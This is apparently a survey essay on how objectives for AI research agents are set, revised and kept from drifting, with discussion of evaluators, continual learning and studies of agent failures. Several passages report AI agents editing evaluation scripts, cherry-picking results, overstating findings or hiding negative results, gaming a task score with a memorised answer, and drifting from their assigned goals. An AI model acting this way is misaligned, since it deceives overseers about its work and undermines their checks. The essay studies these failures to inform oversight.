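| Fixed objective written by a language model | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Fixed share of 320-variable problems solved | 453 | 453 | 62 |

The best solver came from a fixed objective. It needed about 497,000 steps with 2,560 variables, fewer than any solver from the vote. But the second run with the same objective did much worse, and there are too few runs to say which method is better on average. With the objective in the last row, the score could not rise any further once a solver could handle 320 variables, and the search made no progress on larger problems. Zhang and colleagues chose this poor objective because they expected it to fail in this way.

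The vote did correct one serious mistake by ranking a solver 172nd out of 414. The expert objective had ranked it second based on its results with up to 320 variables, although nobody had tested it on anything larger.

However, objectives can agree because they share a mistake. A group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the weight, and 90% after the supervising agent's adjustments. The rule also gives little weight to a new objective that captures something the others miss, because its rankings will differ from theirs. In Maxwell's time, an objective that favoured theories linking electricity to light might have received no weight.

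### Revising the problem and the evaluator as well

SAGA can't change the kind of thing it is looking for. If people ask for a small molecule, it won't look for a nanobody instead, even if a nanobody would be better. The "Discovery Foundation Models" that Yang and colleagues propose could make such changes. For instance, if two explanations predict the same result in every available test, the system should look for a new measurement instead of more explanations.

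Their design for such a system, Zetema, keeps a linked record of problems, hypotheses, evidence and revised conclusions. It can follow several interpretations of a failure at once and return to an abandoned one if new evidence supports it. An expensive or risky action must first pass checks, which can include human approval. Zetema would also learn general research skills, such as when to look for a hidden variable. It would try a new skill on past cases first, then run it alongside live projects without affecting them, and only then use it in decisions.

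Zetema is mostly a specification that describes what each part should do but not how to build it. The working example is GALILEO, a narrower system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible treatments and tests them with robots and by hand. Yang and colleagues report that laboratory results over five rounds changed its choice of tests, its hypotheses and its design rules. They treat this as evidence that experiments can guide revision, and treat the claim that one general system could do the same across fields as a separate one. They also have an interest in the idea's success, since they appear to be building a company around it. Yang gives a contact address at Phai Labs, through which they are recruiting scientists for a collaboration programme.

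### The regress problem

A system that revises its objective needs some way to tell an improvement from a mere change. This leads to a regress:

1. Replacing objective A with objective B is an improvement only by some standard.
2. If the standard is A, the system can accept B only as a better way of achieving A, so its underlying aim hasn't changed.
3. If the standard is B, the test is far too easy, because the results that B favours will naturally score well on B.
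4. If the standard is a third objective, C, the system needs a reason to trust C.
5. The series therefore continues forever, goes in a circle, or stops at something the system doesn't revise.

EURISKO's idle nights are an example of step 3, because doing nothing was an excellent result under the rules it had just adopted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the regress and use a vote to avoid relying on a single higher objective. But their voting rule and test problems stayed fixed. To compare the vote with other methods, they also had to choose a fixed measure themselves, the largest problem size solved.

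The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank while standing on the others. Similarly, a scientist can use accuracy to judge a new idea of simplicity, and later reconsider what counts as accuracy. This comparison is a good argument that no single standard has to stay fixed forever, but some standards must stay fixed during each revision. Many small revisions could also eventually take a system far from what people wanted. Preventing that requires at least one standard that the system can't replace by itself.

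In every round, SAGA gives the planner and analyser the same written goal, which Du and colleagues call a "persistent scientific charter". A broad goal leaves room for discovery. Suppose a system in the 1850s aimed to find the laws of electricity and magnetism, and began by minimising prediction error. If its analyser detected that an electrical measurement was close to the speed of light, the planner could add an objective for explaining the match, and that objective would favour Maxwell's theory.

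But the same goal would also allow the planner to ignore the match and keep reducing small errors. Broad goals also rarely specify how to make trade-offs. One antibiotic might score 0.5 for activity and 0.6 for safety, and another 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying the scores ranks the second higher, 0.32 to 0.30. If the planner squares the activity score to give it more weight, the first ranks higher, 0.15 to 0.13. Both formulas fit the instruction to find effective and safe antibiotics.

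A system can rewrite its scoring code, but that doesn't change whether a compound kills bacteria. Physical experiments are therefore the best protection against a system that raises its score without getting better results, but they don't determine which results matter. In one antibiotic study, compound 4 would have been the best candidate if the team had measured only the effect on bacteria. Compound 8 looked better only because the team also tested the compounds on human cells. A system that chooses its own experiments could leave out a test that would count against its preferred candidate.

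**Human approval.** People can object to faults that nobody thought to write down. In a co-pilot run of the antibiotic task, a scientist looked at the top ten molecules, saw that some would be hard to make, and asked for a new objective. But people have limited time and may approve a revision because it sounds reasonable. If the system learns which proposals they accept, their approval becomes another proxy. Their judgment is also least reliable in a new field, where nobody has much experience of which objectives work.

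### What people should control

The three standards work best together, because each can catch mistakes that the others miss. A system can safely change weights, proxies and intermediate objectives quite freely, since people can check the results against the goal and experiments. A few parts should change only with human permission.

The first is the goal itself, along with any limits on harm. No experiment can determine how much toxicity is acceptable in return for a stronger antibiotic, and the people who would bear the risk should have a say in that decision.

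People should also control the final tests, the raw data and the record of which method produced which result. A system that can edit these can raise its score more easily than by doing better research. EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic raised its score by editing a list of discoverers. In early experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents modify evaluation scripts and select favourable results.

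Dangerous or irreversible experiments need separate permission, even when a revised objective gives them a high score. The revision might be wrong, and the experiment could do damage before anyone finds out.

For ordinary revisions, people could compare the ten best candidates under the old objective with the ten best under the new one, without knowing which list is which. A chemist may find it easier to judge twenty molecules than the formula used to score them, and the comparison would show what the change does in practice. The system should keep the old objective so people can reverse a revision that turns out badly.

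Human control of the goal should still allow it to change. For example, the Sussex team whose oscillator circuit turned out to be a radio receiver could have decided to study receivers instead. A research system could identify such a result, explain why it might matter, propose a new goal, and let the people it works for decide.

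## Keeping an objective while the agent goes on learning

An objective can stop working as intended even if nobody revises it. As the agent learns, the same experiment may earn a different score, a term in the goal may turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, or the agent may gradually start pursuing a different goal.

### Agents that never stop learning

A program that has found the best way to play a game can stop learning. *Continual reinforcement learning* deals with problems in which stopping is a mistake. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define it in three steps:

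1. Designers choose a *basis*, which is a set of fixed ways to behave. It might contain every possible setting of the weights in a particular neural network.
2. A learning agent switches between members of the basis as it gains experience. It is a *continual learning agent* if there is no possible history after which it behaves like a single member forever.
3. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all of the best available agents are continual learning agents.

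In one example, an agent moves around a small grid that has ten versions, each with different walls and rewards. The version has a 0.1% chance of changing at each step, and the agent isn't told when it does. Over 250 runs, an agent with a constant learning rate collected more reward than one whose learning rate fell to zero.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 for 1,000 trials and then starts to give 0. An agent that estimates the reward by averaging all its trials needs another 1,000 trials to bring its estimate down to 0.5. If it instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the estimate falls below 0.5 after seven trials.

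The definition depends on the basis. If the basis includes a rule that detects which version of the grid is active and acts accordingly, an agent can follow that one rule forever and no longer counts as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues reply that limits on memory and computing usually determine the basis in practice. Sigaud and colleagues object that the definition describes a problem in terms of the agents that solve it.

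The definition does not require the objective to change. The measure of the agent's performance, such as average reward, stays the same while its behaviour never stops changing.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, set stricter conditions that are closer to real research. The agent runs without interruption, and no reset undoes the consequences of its actions. Nobody tells it which task it is doing or when the task changes, although people can still ask it for results. It learns throughout, with limited storage, model size and computing. Meinert and colleagues list ten desirable properties for such agents and know of no published test in which one agent had all ten.

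A laboratory works under similar conditions, since it can't recover a tissue sample it has used up. The limit on memory matters most for objectives because it forces the agent to forget something.

### Paying twice for the same result

Suppose a chemistry agent is rewarded for prediction error, measured in bits, so that less probable observations earn more. It gives a salt a 1/8 chance of dissolving in a new solvent, sees it dissolve, and earns 3 bits. If it repeats the test the next day, when it puts the probability at 0.95, it earns 0.07 bits. A year of training on other solvents then makes the agent forget what it learned, so its estimate falls to 1/4 and the same test earns 2 bits.

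*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in the Atari game James Bond. The agent earned a bonus when a small network mispredicted features of the screen. Every game opened with the same screen, so the bonus for that screen should have shrunk. It kept rising, apparently because the agent survived longer as it improved, so the network trained on many other screens between openings.

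They reproduced the effect in a 10-by-10 grid, with an agent that moved at random. When the agent returned to the start every 200 steps, the bonus for the starting square fell. When the time between returns gradually increased, or the agent never returned, the bonus rose. Regular resets can therefore hide a problem that would appear in the setting that Meinert and colleagues describe.

Even slight forgetting can ruin a search. In another test, Hwang and colleagues set the bonus for an observation to 1/√*N*, where *N* was the number of visits, and multiplied *N* by a factor γ at each iteration to imitate forgetting. An observation with a count of 100 earns a bonus of 0.1. With γ = 0.999, its count falls close to 1 after about 4,600 iterations without a visit, and it earns almost 1 again. In a maze of six rooms, the agent's average reward reached 0.6 without forgetting, but was lower with γ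 = 0.9995 and almost zero with γ = 0.999.

Forgetting can also make an agent abandon a promising direction. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this *detachment*. The agent explores part of an area, which uses up the novelty bonus there, then spends so long elsewhere that it forgets how to get back. The unexplored part is as promising as before, but no bonus remains on the route to it. The chemistry agent could lose a family of solvents this way if the easy tests stopped giving a bonus and it then forgot how to prepare the solvents.

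It is sometimes right to reward an agent again for an old result. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna-Q+ agent, which received a bonus that grew with the time since it last visited a state. The bonus makes sense if the world may have changed since that visit, and laboratories recalibrate their instruments for the same reason.

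Keeping old knowledge reduces the problem. Hwang and colleagues stored separate prediction networks for different parts of a game and reused the relevant one when the agent returned to a part, which improved results in games with varied scenes. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), an agent that kept retraining on stored experience showed no sign of forgetting an object after the researchers removed it from the agent's surroundings. A similar agent's errors rose sharply when the researchers removed the object and emptied the agent's store at the same time. Both methods need storage, which the stricter setting limits.

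A research agent could also check each result against a permanent log before receiving a novelty bonus for it. The check would have to match results that are the same but worded differently. Giving the bonus only once per result may still not help, since *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding exploration within each episode didn't consistently help agents transfer what they had learned to later tasks.

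### When a goal's terms disappear

As an agent learns, it can also lose the concepts people used to state its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. In its example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, in which case it can't tell which states satisfy the goal.

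De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. Let *U*₀ be the utility of each old state, and let φ(*i* | *j*) be the probability that new state *j* corresponds to old state *i*. The utility of new state *j* is then

*U*₁(*j*) = Σᵢ φ(*i* | *j*) *U*₀(*i*)

To find φ, a program also looks for a map in the other direction. It adjusts both maps until the two models, with states translated back and forth, make nearly the same predictions about what each action does and what the sensors show. The program measures the remaining differences with Kullback–Leibler divergence and doesn't use the names of the states.

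De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation from ten runs, with numbers rounded. The last row uses the same translation for a different goal, standing in the third of the four old cells.

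| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal does not change. The second becomes "stand next to the right-hand end". If the person who set it had wanted the agent two steps from the left-hand end, perhaps because there was a switch there, the agent would now go to the wrong cell. This can happen because the translation preserves the structure of the model, which never included the reason for the goal.

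Suppose that in 1880 someone told a research agent to explain the ether, the medium that most physicists believed carried light through space. The agent decides that it first needs an instrument at rest in the ether. Its model has two states, "at rest" with a utility of 1 and "drifting" with a utility of 0. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 has no such distinction, so one state replaces the two. Whatever probabilities φ contains, that state has a single utility, so the goal no longer gives the agent a reason to choose one action over another.

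Other versions of the goal would still make sense in relativity, such as "find out how light crosses empty space" or "predict what optical instruments will show". A physicist would probably accept an answer to the first that did without the ether. But an agent that took its instructions literally would have a reason to prefer Lorentz's rival theory, which kept the ether. People should therefore make sure that an agent doesn't judge theories by whether they preserve its assignment.

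It would help to record the reason for a goal along with the goal itself. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes an agent that builds a symbolic model of its world and sets itself problems to improve that model. The agent is instructed to state goals only in terms that the model already contains, and to explain why each problem is useful. If the agent later dropped one of those terms from the model, the explanation could help it or a person choose a replacement goal.

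De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, but new fields of research often depend on new instruments.

### Credit that arrives years later

The archive of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 relied on in 2020 began in 1971. If a research agent had decided to start it, the agent would have waited 49 years for the most important evidence that the decision was good. By then the agent's weights, memories and concepts might all have changed.

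Many learning methods also multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If the agent makes one decision a day and γ is 0.99, a reward 49 years away keeps about 1 part in 10⁷⁸ of its value. If γ is 0.9999, it keeps about 17%.

The higher discount factor can also make an agent wait much longer to learn from a decision. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together can change the total by no more than a chosen amount. For rewards between 0 and 1, a total scaled to the same range, and one step per day, the effective horizon for a change of at most 0.01 is 459 days with γ = 0.99 and about 126 years with γ = 0.9999. The paper's proposed agent learns from a decision only after it has seen all the rewards within a fixed number of steps.

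By the time an agent receives credit for a choice, it may no longer be inclined to make that choice. One standard correction multiplies the update by the current probability of the choice divided by its probability when the agent made it. If the agent had a 20% chance of starting an archive then and has a 0.1% chance now, the correction multiplies the update by 0.005, so the agent learns almost nothing from the credit when it most needs to.

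Late credit may therefore be more useful for training an evaluator. The outcome shows which early forecasts of the archive's value were accurate, whichever version of the agent made the decision. The evaluator could then reward similar projects when they start instead of decades later. This works only if someone has kept the forecasts and the alternatives that the agent rejected. An evaluator trained mostly on quick successes would repeat the mistake of citation models, which undervalue papers that gain recognition late.

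### When the agent and its evaluator both learn

Suppose an agent designs battery materials, and chemists compare pairs of its designs to train an evaluator. At first, the designs with detailed production plans are usually the practical ones, so the evaluator learns to give detailed plans higher scores. The agent then learns to write detailed plans for everything, including materials nobody can make. The chemists notice and retrain the evaluator on the latest designs, and the agent adapts again. After several rounds, the evaluator may have become worse at judging the kinds of design the agent stopped producing.

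Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, that trained evaluators are prone to overfitting and may introduce reward hacking. In self-rewarding, a language model judges its own outputs, so training can change the agent and the evaluator together.

Scores from different versions of an evaluator can also be impossible to compare. Evaluators trained on pairs commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer A to B is

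1/(1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A design that scores 3 has an 88% chance of beating one that scores 1, and a design that scores 103 has the same chance against one that scores 101. If the average score rises from 1 to 3 after people retrain the evaluator, the designs may not have improved. People could test each new evaluator on a fixed set of old designs with known laboratory results.

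### Experiments on goal drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) finds a case in a report by The AI Scientist. The report's stated aim was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. The system implemented a new training schedule, but its work conflicted with that aim. An automated reviewer that checks only whether a paper's methods match its results can miss such a conflict.

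Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund (*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news and emails to push it towards the other goal, without telling it to switch. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

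When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. In another test, the agent had to pursue a different goal temporarily before returning to its main one, and it drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. A research agent might similarly go on reviewing the literature long after it had read enough to start the experiment.

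Newer models did much better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2025, and all of them kept almost perfectly to the profit goal under pressure for 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Research agents that inherit long logs from earlier versions of themselves could pick up drift in the same way.

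Unclear instructions caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the goal perfectly until the instructions required it to reinvest money from shares it already held. Some models had the opposite problem and kept pursuing an old goal. When Menon and colleagues changed the main instruction from profit to emissions partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Claude that reasons before it acts usually switched.

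None of these models' weights changed during the tests, so the drift came from the text in their context. Agents that save lessons for later can drift in other ways. According to *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), an agent that remembers being rewarded for breaking rules can become steadily more willing to break them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memories could weaken safety behaviour and encourage reward hacking, and that the change was sometimes abrupt. *SEABench* (2026) tests for such changes when nobody is attacking the agent. It compares the agent's behaviour before and after the agent makes a series of updates to itself.

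Much of this evidence comes from simulations with an obvious right answer, whereas in research a change of question may be an improvement. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a monitor that raises an alarm when the current question becomes too dissimilar from the original. A second check assesses whether accumulated evidence shows that the original question was badly posed, or whether the new one merely suits the work the agent is already doing. The first check would catch an agent that was told to study the theoretical limits of language models and ended up comparing prompts. It might also stop an agent that had correctly abandoned the idea of the ether, so the second check has the difficult task of distinguishing the two cases.

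### A fixed reward with changing subproblems

Sutton's OaK architecture (for "options and knowledge") keeps one reward throughout the agent's life and lets the agent choose its own subproblems. It constructs features of its experience, picks the useful ones, and makes bringing about each one a subproblem. It learns a skill, called an *option*, for each subproblem, then learns what the skill leads to and uses that to plan.

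A laboratory robot might receive a reward for each gram of pure product. If it notices that clear solutions often come before high yields, it can practise making clear solutions. If clarity later turns out not to matter, it can drop that subproblem. The reward never depended on clarity, so the robot's main objective is unaffected.

This protects the main objective from changes in the agent's concepts, and the reward doesn't depend on what the agent knows. But somebody still has to supply a reward. That is easy when the goal is to make more grams of a product, which can be weighed. An agent that looks for unknown fields needs an evaluator for results that nobody can describe yet, and OaK doesn't provide one.

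Sutton presented the complete architecture in 2025 as a vision for future work, but some of its parts are older and researchers have tested them separately. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) covers Sutton's 1999 options framework and Horde, a 2011 system that represented knowledge as a large set of predictions. The architecture depends on networks that can learn indefinitely, but Meinert and colleagues note that long training on changing data can gradually damage a network's ability to learn.

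### Objectives from universal AI theory

The theory of universal AI studies ideal agents that can learn in almost any environment. The best known is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which combines Solomonoff induction with planning to maximise total reward. The reward is part of what the agent observes, so it keeps its meaning when the agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc accepts that this approach avoids ontological crises but finds it unsatisfactory. People care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that an agent may learn to manipulate.

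Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. They prove that, with suitable settings, it eventually performs almost as well as possible. The proof assumes that the agent's set of hypotheses already contains the correct prediction of its own future rewards, which is a large assumption when research may require a concept that nobody has yet.

The guarantee also compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that had destroyed an irreplaceable sample could still count as almost optimal if it made good decisions afterwards. AIQI keeps choosing random actions at a fixed rate. If it chooses randomly among 100 possible actions 1% of the time, it has at least a 63% chance of trying any particular dangerous action within 10,000 steps.

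AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Kim and Lee tested a computable approximation of AIQI, but neither the proof nor the approximation helps people decide what a research agent's reward should be.

### Regular checks by people and experiments

A third approach is to check the current objective against the original purpose at intervals. *Argus* (2026) describes a system that separates the user's lasting intention from the working objective, constraints and tests for success, which can all change as evidence comes in. A change of direction requires evidence that the old objective was unreachable or badly specified, as well as approval from an authorised role. The system records the reason for each change and refers contradictions that need human judgement to a person.

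The Argus team point out that a justified change of objective looks the same from the outside as a failure that the agent has explained away. In one of their research projects, the system decided seven times to go back to an earlier stage, then turned an unsuccessful search for a method into a study of negative results. That may have been the most valuable use of the data, or it may have been the easiest paper to finish.

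The team's numerical tests mostly use fixed goals. On 731 software tasks, Argus solved about 78%, compared with 59% for a simpler agent, but used 1.41 times as many tokens. A separate reviewer rejected 43 solutions as incomplete, and 34 of those tasks later passed the official tests. This is some evidence that independent review catches unfinished work, but it doesn't show that the reviewer can tell a better objective from a more convenient one. The weights of Argus's models also never change, so the tests don't cover agents that learn by updating their weights.

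Another way to preserve a goal is to store it outside the language model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent in which ordinary code stores and updates the plans. The agent never abandoned its plan when it could see the stored copy, but its abandonment score rose from 0 to 1 when it could not. Part of that increase follows from the measurement, because the score compares the agent's actions with a plan it could no longer see. The test also used one game, with two usable runs without the plan, and the agent never completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

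A better test of regular checks would give agents some goals that are impossible or based on a false concept and others that are only difficult. The agents would keep learning between tasks, and the researchers would know which goals should change. A good system would revise the flawed goals and keep pursuing the difficult ones.

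## Whether the objective is what holds research agents back

Designing better objectives is worthwhile only if research agents fail for lack of a good one. Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind thinks this is largely why they fail. "The key is, do you have the right signal?" she asked in her 2026 talk, and Air Street Press sums up her view by saying that the search is the easy part. One of her examples is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which no human would have played and which helped win the game. AlphaGo could find such a move because the rules of Go determine who has won. An open scientific question has no such rules, so deciding what counts as progress is a large part of the work.

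The rival explanation is that agents have poor judgement and don't manage projects well. If so, they would fail even with a clear question and a description of a good answer.

### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict that agents will do worse on open-ended research than on scored tasks, so finding that gap doesn't favor either one. Their predictions differ on other observations.

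| Situation | If agents lack a good signal | If agents have poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets accurate feedback on its work | The work improves a lot | The work improves little |
| The task has a clear and accurate score | The agent does well | The agent still wastes effort and makes avoidable mistakes |
| A project fails | The agent has competently pursued the wrong aim | The agent has noticed the problem and carried on anyway |
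| Software forces the agent to use its time and fix known flaws | The work improves little | The work improves a lot |

A poor objective and poor judgement can both be true explanations of what holds a research agent back, because designers use objectives in training as well as during a project. An agent may lack good judgement because its training never rewarded it. Watching a trained agent work can show whether it lacks a signal during the project, but not whether a better training objective would have made it a better researcher.

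Air Street Press also reports that agents improve quickly on open problems and then stall, while human experts keep improving. This doesn't clearly favour Raileanu's explanation, because one of the example problems, speeding up a program for a graphics chip, already has a score. She could reply that a score for the final result doesn't show which intermediate ideas are worth keeping.

### Shadow evaluations

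*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that human researchers had answered in unpublished papers. In these *shadow evaluations*, an agent gets a paper's main question, and the paper's authors review what the agent produces. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have memorised the answer and can't find it online.

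The team used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was about creating an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and had six days, $3,000 in language model credits, additional GPU credits, and web access.

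The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

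The alarm project is a useful test because people can measure how well an alarm works. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, knew from his own work that those signals fail, but he called the agent's general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's alternative alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since alarms can be scored, the lack of a score can't fully explain this failure. However, the question also asked for a method that exploited something special about this kind of model, which is harder to score.

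### Sorting the failures

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs. The last column gives the explanation that each one favours.

| Failure | Example | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of what a good paper needs | Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data | Partly a missing signal |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | They narrowed their claims and added caveats | Poor judgement |
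| Failure to leave dead ends | The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and kept to its negative result for the rest of the project | Poor judgement |
| Poor use of time and money | Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent | Poor judgement |
| Ignoring instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit | Poor judgement |

The agents' response to criticism is the most informative of these. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents therefore had evidence that their work was inadequate, but they didn't rethink it. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded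 each one."

However, the signal was far from perfect. The AI reviewer mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave it too much weight. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them as a reward in training. The remedy for poor judgement would then be a better training objective.

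The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Both started with more exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. This counts against the idea that the agents were skilfully exploiting a bad proxy.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. If the agent stopped early, the software sent it a new review and restarted it. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best idea properly. It did use a real example of changing data, but the paper again contributed nothing new, so making an agent use its budget is evidently not enough if it spends the money badly.

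Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail in these ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of them co-authored the evaluation. The team didn't give human researchers the same six days, so the results don't show how well a person would have done. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

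The team also disagrees about the explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that some co-authors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents committed to an approach too early and couldn't use the feedback. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study.

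### Failures on a hundred tasks

Fei and colleagues looked for failures on a larger scale, running eight combinations of a language model and an agent program on all 100 of their tasks, both open-ended and target-based. Their judging agent checked each of the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure and found about 16 kinds in an average run. The table shows some of the most common.

| Failure | Share of runs | Explanation it favours |
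|---|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own work but didn't fix it | 82.5% | Poor judgement |
| Overstated its findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% | Either |
| Drew a conclusion that the method didn't support | 77.5% | Poor judgement |
| Wrote code that didn't match the method it described | 72.1% | Poor judgement |
| Tested a claim in a circular way or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% | Either |
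| Chose a measure that didn't reflect the research aim | 68.1% | Missing signal |

In one run, an agent reported that a simple model predicted the energy demand of heating and cooling systems with 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent recognized, without needing a new objective, that this made the comparison worthless. It called its headline finding "uninterpretable" but still opened the abstract with it.

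Agents also made poor decisions when they had a clear score. One task averaged the results of six problems, and the agent scored −12.1 on one of them. It correctly identified this as the main weakness, but after one failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent the rest of its effort raising another problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average. Reducing the −12.1 loss by only 5% would have added 0.10.

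Other cases fit Raileanu's explanation better. One agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve differential equations. It found the exact solution to one equation, sin(π*x*), in the accompanying notes and submitted that without reading the training data. Its score was nearly perfect, but it hadn't learned the method the task was meant to test.

Fei and colleagues conclude that adding a score "just creates a new target to game." They base this on individual cases like the differential equations. They warn against comparing the target-based tasks with the open-ended ones, because the two groups cover different fields and kinds of contribution, so their study can't show whether agents fail more or less often when they have a score.

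Some of the failures attributed to a wrong measure may not be the agents' fault. Nobody told them which quantity the original paper had measured, so an agent could have chosen a different but equally sensible one.

The study also leaves open whether a better agent program would help. Fei and colleagues blame the language models, because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and agent program. But six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one program. Fei and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a program that withholds a report until the agent has fixed any flaw it found or withdrawn the affected claim.

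### Practice on generated research tasks

If poor judgement is the problem, agents might improve with practice on many different research tasks. Raileanu also favours this approach, alongside rewards for measurable progress and a search for varied ideas. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on which she is a senior author, describes DiscoGen, a system that generates such tasks. DiscoBench is a small, fixed set of DiscoGen tasks for testing agents.

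A typical task asks the agent to invent part of a machine-learning method, such as the rule that measures an image classifier's errors during training. The agent can try out its ideas on some datasets, and the evaluator then scores the result on others that the agent hasn't seen. For a field with *m* replaceable parts, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the underlying software, the number of possible tasks is usually

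6*b*(2^*m* − 1)(3^*d* − 2^(*d*+1) + 1)

The 6 is three ways of scoring multiplied by two starting points. The first bracket is the number of ways to choose which parts to invent, and the second is the number of ways to divide the datasets between development and testing, where some may be left out. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two versions, which gives 4,200 tasks.

The 14 fields together contain about 99 billion tasks, far more than the 400 million that Air Street Press mentions. But about 98% of these tasks come from one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, and many differ only in their combination of parts and datasets. Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling the fields evenly.

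The agents tested did poorly even though every task had a score. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the three language models, produced working solutions in about 66% of attempts. On unseen datasets, its Elo rating was 998, compared with 1,144 for standard methods, which means the standard methods would win about 70% of comparisons. The agent could have matched them by writing out the standard method. Many failures came from syntax errors or from code that worked only on the datasets the agent had practised on. All three were open models from 2025, so stronger models might do better.

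Goldie and colleagues also tested whether practice on more tasks helps with new ones. They kept the agent's weights fixed and had another language model revise the agent's instructions 30 times, based on the agent's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks.

| Different tasks used | Rating on new tasks in familiar fields | Rating in unfamiliar fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
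| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

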